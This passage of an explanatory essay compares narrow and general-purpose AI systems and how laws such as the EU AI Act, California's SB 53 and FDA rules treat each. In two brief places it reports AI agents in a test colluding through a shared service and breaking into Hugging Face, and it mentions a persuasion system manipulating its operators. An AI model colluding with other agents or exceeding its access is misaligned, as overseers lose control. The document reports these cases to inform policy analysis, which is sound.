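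Lending has similar problems. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared older statistical models of mortgage default with machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning. Such harms may be small for each person, but one model can make millions of decisions before anyone notices.

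### Can narrow systems add up to a general one?

In principle, narrow systems can be combined to do anything a general system can. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that every computer program is a combination of very simple operations. Drexler expects his services to provide general intelligence when people use them together. A company could link one system for persuasive writing, one for hacking and one for planning, and have all the skills that Bengio and colleagues wanted to keep apart.

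Combined systems can also go wrong without becoming intelligent. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen described two booksellers whose programs set prices by looking at each other's. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.2706 times the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

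The price rose by about 27 percent a round. At that rate, a $100 price would pass $23 million in about 52 rounds. Each program followed a sensible rule, and testing either one alone would have revealed no fault.

A slower version of this could affect whole organisations if firms hand more and more decisions to narrow systems that each improve something easy to measure, such as clicks or sales. The firms might come to depend on these systems too much to change direction, even though no system had escaped. Competition offers some protection, because a firm that increases this month's sales by annoying its customers may lose those customers next year.

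The best reply to the worry about combining narrow systems is that they have to communicate to work together, and engineers can restrict what each one sends to which others and give none of them access to everything. A system that coordinates the others would need particular attention, because it might have to be fairly general. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. Using systems with different designs and training would probably help prevent it, because they would have fewer tendencies in common.

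The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that systems are easy to keep separate. The agents were supposed to be separate, but they communicated through a shared service they found. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. However, the agents were copies of a few closely related general models, and many had the same problem to solve. A weather model and a credit-scoring model have no common language for making a plan, so the incident is much weaker evidence about them.

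People can also connect narrow parts deliberately, so separating the parts offers protection only while whoever assembles them wants to keep them apart. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having another program carry out the answers.

### Do useful tasks need breadth?

Some tasks sound narrow but require wide knowledge. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI system that only talks to politicians, to persuade them to ban dangerous AI. To persuade almost anyone, it would need a detailed understanding of how people think and react. It could use the same understanding to manipulate its operators.

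The supplement compares this to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. It also considers a system that produces only mathematical proofs for another program to check. The output would be easy to control, but nobody has found a statement whose proof would stop other developers from building dangerous AI. The supplement concludes that a system strong enough to prevent a disaster caused by such AI would probably be too strong to be safe by default.

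This is a serious objection to plans that rely on a narrow system to save the world. It is much less relevant to a hospital that wants to find tumours in scans, because the hospital doesn't need its software to stop others from building AI systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that most scientific research concerns one field at a time, so narrow systems may be enough for much of it. AlphaFold, for example, has been extremely useful to biologists even though it can't hold a conversation.

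Drexler would reply that even tasks that require broad knowledge can have narrow outputs. This reply works well for translation, where the source text limits what a correct answer can contain. It works less well for negotiating, running a company or giving open-ended advice, where doing the job well may involve planning and influencing people. The objection is strongest for these jobs and weakest where someone can check the result without understanding everything the system knows.

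### Does competition favour general systems?

Even if narrow systems are safer, firms may not choose them. The supplement points out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did little for the economy. ChatGPT, by contrast, made people expect large economic changes because it could help with many kinds of work. General models also perform best in many fields, so a company that insists on narrow systems may lose customers to one that uses general models.

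Large firms have a further reason to combine services. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe how products become more valuable when they work together, as when one supplier provides a firm's email, documents and AI assistant. They add that combining services can spread risk. In 2023, intruders who broke into Microsoft's online email service compromised several American institutions and may have endangered its other customers.

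Their economic case for specialisation draws on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which explains why a weaker producer can still be useful to a stronger one. Suppose a firm has a general system that can review 100 contracts or translate 1,000 letters in an hour, and a narrow one that can translate 800 letters but review no contracts. The general system is better at both jobs, but each hour it spends translating means 100 fewer contracts reviewed, so the firm does better if the narrow system translates.

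This holds only if the general system's time is scarce. A firm that can cheaply run another copy has less reason to keep the narrow translator. Narrow systems are therefore most likely to stay in use where they are much cheaper to run or clearly better at their task. A bank has little reason to pay for a large language model if a small credit-scoring program predicts defaults equally well.

Drexler replies instead that competition doesn't force people to give up the most important decisions. In a market or a battle, the need for speed may favour leaving tactical choices to AI systems. Strategic decisions usually allow more time and carry higher stakes, and people can evaluate AI systems' advice before acting on it. A government could therefore use very capable planning systems without letting them choose its goals.

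Events since 2019 have only partly supported him. He argued that all-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over a collection of services, but Bengio and colleagues describe leading companies as increasingly focused on building such agents. Companies may still keep strategic decisions for themselves, but a general agent with access to their computers can cause serious trouble without being given any.

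## How do laws treat general-purpose and task-specific systems?

A law can impose duties based on what an AI model can do or on what people use a system for. The European Union's AI Act does both. A company that sells a large language model has duties even if it has no particular use in mind, and a company that sells a credit-scoring program will have duties however simple the program is.

### The European definition of a general-purpose model

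The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as an example, so the test is mainly capability. It applies however the developer sells the model, so a shop's chatbot still runs on a general-purpose model even if the shop limits it to discussing deliveries. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also quotes an exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

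"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a numerical test. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

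Engineers usually estimate the training computation of a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. The threshold falls within that range.

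By the same formula, the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. The threshold is only a guide, and a model below it can still qualify if it is general enough. The Act's preamble, quoted in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), suggests treating models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision.

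A model above the threshold can also be too narrow to qualify. Dastra, a compliance software company, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech. The guidelines likewise exclude models built only to play chess or forecast the weather. AlphaFold and ESM-2 would presumably be excluded too, since they produce protein structures and representations instead of language or pictures. This makes sense as a test of breadth, but it can leave a protein-design tool outside these rules however dangerous its designs might be.

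### Duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built the models, inform the firms that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the guidelines' threshold for generality. Providers must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as having systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

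A fixed threshold will go out of date as developers learn to train capable models more cheaply. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

### Duties that depend on the use

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on the system's purpose. One list covers uses such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Another covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A credit-scoring model with a dozen inputs can therefore be high-risk, while a chatbot that writes poems is not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy.

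According to the National Law Review, the duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Older systems are also exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that lawfully puts a credit-scoring system on the market in November 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption relies on an unchanged system remaining about as safe as it was, but the Epic sepsis model shows that the same software can perform much worse on different patients.

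Breadth still affects who supervises a high-risk system. If a company builds a recruitment assistant on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office supervises it. If a small firm trains a recruitment program from scratch, a national authority normally supervises it. National authorities supervise several fields either way, including critical infrastructure and medical devices.

The 2026 amendments also distinguish between the two kinds of system when setting out who can assess them. Some high-risk systems need an independent assessment before sale, and assessors must state which technologies they are competent to examine. Ordinary machine learning is divided into five categories, such as systems that process images or structured data. Generative systems and those built on general-purpose models share a single separate category. An assessor approved for a program that finds tumours in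 scans may therefore need further approval to assess a chatbot that answers questions about tumours.

### Who is responsible after a modification

A firm can become legally responsible for a high-risk system that someone else built. Wang and colleagues note that under the Act, a user who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose becomes its provider. If a firm buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, it has created a high-risk recruitment system and takes on the provider's duties, even if it has not changed any parameters.

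Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties then generally cover only what it changed, such as the data it added. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computation the original used, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

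A third of the original computation is a very large modification. For O'Brien's models, it would mean further training on about 183 billion tokens. The retraining that restored the filtered knowledge took only 300 million tokens, or about 0.05 percent of the original computation. The medical fine-tuning that made one version of Llama far more willing to give dangerous answers almost certainly used less than a third too.

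The rule spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for the companies that train large models. If a small firm sells its model for a high-risk use, the rules for that use still apply. But a firm could remove a general chatbot's safety training and avoid both sets of duties, as long as it didn't offer the chatbot for a high-risk use. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection or helping people commit crimes, might still apply.

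Under American liability law, the supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into the product. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the rest of the product. When a hospital fine-tunes a model, its work and the model supplier's end up in the same parameters, and the court may need a long technical inquiry to decide who caused a harmful answer.

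### Breadth and computing power in American rules

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies tests of both breadth and size. Under the law, a foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (DLA Piper, 2025). It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

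The EU's definition mentions data only as an example, whereas California's requires that a model be trained on broad data. A company could spend 10²⁷ operations training a model only on protein sequences, and California's law probably wouldn't cover it. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation.

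The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, whether or not the training data was broad. It also covered models distilled from these if their computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

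Wang and colleagues found that the New York bill's definition of AI did not match its rules. The bill defined AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which describes a credit-scoring program, but its rules on the theft of model weights were clearly meant for generative models. A New Mexico bill had the opposite problem. It covered generated content but required developers to disclose the factors in the data behind each output, which a lender can do for a credit score but nobody can do for a chatbot's poem.

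President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was unusual in treating some narrow models as the greater concern. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Must the model be broad? | Operations used in training |
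|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Yes, judged by capability | More than 10²³, as a guide |
| EU, systemic risk | Yes | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| California, frontier model | Yes, in data, design and adaptability | More than 10²⁶ |
| New York bill as passed in June 2025 | No | More than 10²⁶, with a minimum cost |
| 2023 order, models in general | No | More than 10²⁶ |
| 2023 order, mainly biological sequences | No, narrow data lowered the threshold | More than 10²³ |

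In Europe, the 10²³ threshold helps to show that a language model is broad enough to regulate. The American order used the same number as the point at which a model trained on a narrow subject might be dangerous enough to report.

The order's lower threshold was sensible in principle, because dangerous biological models can be much smaller than chatbots. But it covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it would have missed one trained on 40 percent biological sequences and 60 percent ordinary text. It would also have missed the software that proposed toxic compounds in Urbina's experiment, because that software worked with small molecules and needed little computation.

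### Approving a medical device for a stated purpose

Under American law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent from evidence such as labels and advertising. A company could therefore need FDA clearance to sell a language model for reading X-rays, but not to sell the same model as a writing aid.

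Makers of most AI medical devices get them onto the American market by comparing them with a device that is already legally sold. The maker has to show that the new device has the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. For a program that checks adults' chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, the stated purpose determines which patients and images the maker should include in the tests. Task-specific systems are easier to test because a purpose like this gives evaluators a clear target and a limited scope.

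A change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety normally requires a new application to the FDA. This rule suits a metal implant better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

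For example, the maker of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95 percent of collapsed lungs in a fixed test. The plan also shouldn't change the program's intended use, so the maker couldn't use it to add tumour detection.

Generative models are harder to fit into this system. A program approved only for summarising patient records might also suggest a diagnosis if a doctor asked for one. The maker may also depend on another company's general model. If that company replaces the model, the device's behaviour could change in ways the maker never listed in its plan.

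The FDA took these problems to an advisory committee in November 2024. A manufacturer can reduce them by keeping the underlying model at one version and restricting the output to a short list of findings, although restricting the output removes much of what makes a generative model useful.

Regulation by stated purpose also leaves a gap for general systems. A patient can describe chest pain to a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose, while a small program sold only to assess chest pain may need FDA review, even though the small program might well be safer.

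### The model or the use as the target

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should usually target uses and their effects. Task-specific systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. Uses of a general model have much less in common. A bedtime story it writes may be unsuitable for children, a legal document may cite invented cases, and code may have security flaws.

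Because the uses differ so much, rules for the model itself tend to rely on technical properties such as size and training computation. Wang and colleagues consider these poor proxies for risk, since a misinformation bot might cause harm with little computation, while a harmless climate model might need a great deal. The climate example is less persuasive against the laws in Europe and California, because both apply only to broad models and would probably exclude a climate model. The misinformation bot is a stronger example, since a small model would fall outside the California law and the EU's rules on systemic risk.

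Companies can also change their methods to avoid a technical rule. Wang and colleagues compare this with the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops, which targeted a particular way of altering DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be at least as risky. An AI developer might similarly distil a large model to stay below a computing threshold.

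Supporters of rules for models reply that some dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use for the model. A thief could steal a model's weights before its release, or a model could attack other computers while its developer is testing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. No hospital, bank or employer was using them at the time, so rules for particular industries would hardly have applied.

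California's approach can apply at this stage because it covers developers once they have started training a frontier model, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A threshold only determines which developers must follow the rules, and making a model safer also depends on tests that can detect the danger. Wang and colleagues doubt that tests can do this before release. They criticise SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, for requiring developers to judge whether a model could cause critical harm without knowing how people would use it.

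Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computing thresholds also have practical advantages. Regulators can check them fairly easily, apply them equally to different companies and exempt small developers. They also let regulators intervene before a disaster for which compensation would be useless. Nuclear regulators likewise control access to dangerous materials instead of waiting for someone to misuse them.

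Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical for the danger in question; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They say catastrophic risks such as bioweapons and loss of control might justify such rules, so they disagree with supporters of model-level rules less than their main recommendation suggests. The two sides still disagree about how many dangers meet these conditions and how well computing power identifies the models that pose them.

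Governments can also strengthen barriers to biological weapons outside the AI system by screening orders for biological materials, licensing researchers and inspecting laboratories. These controls work whether a dangerous design came from a chatbot, a narrow protein model or a person. They could fail if an AI system found a way to use materials that nobody controls. Cyberattacks are harder to stop this way, because an AI agent with internet access may already have everything it needs.

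A new ban in the EU's AI Act combines both approaches. From 2 December 2026, it covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell a system intended for this. A general image generator is also banned if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such images and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose.

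The provider of a general model can comply by, for example, cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse or filtering its output. The safeguards have to work well in practice but needn't be perfect. Such a rule is feasible because lawmakers could define the forbidden output fairly precisely, and a tester can try to produce it. A similar rule for bad medical advice, or for an agent that exceeds its instructions, would be much harder to write.
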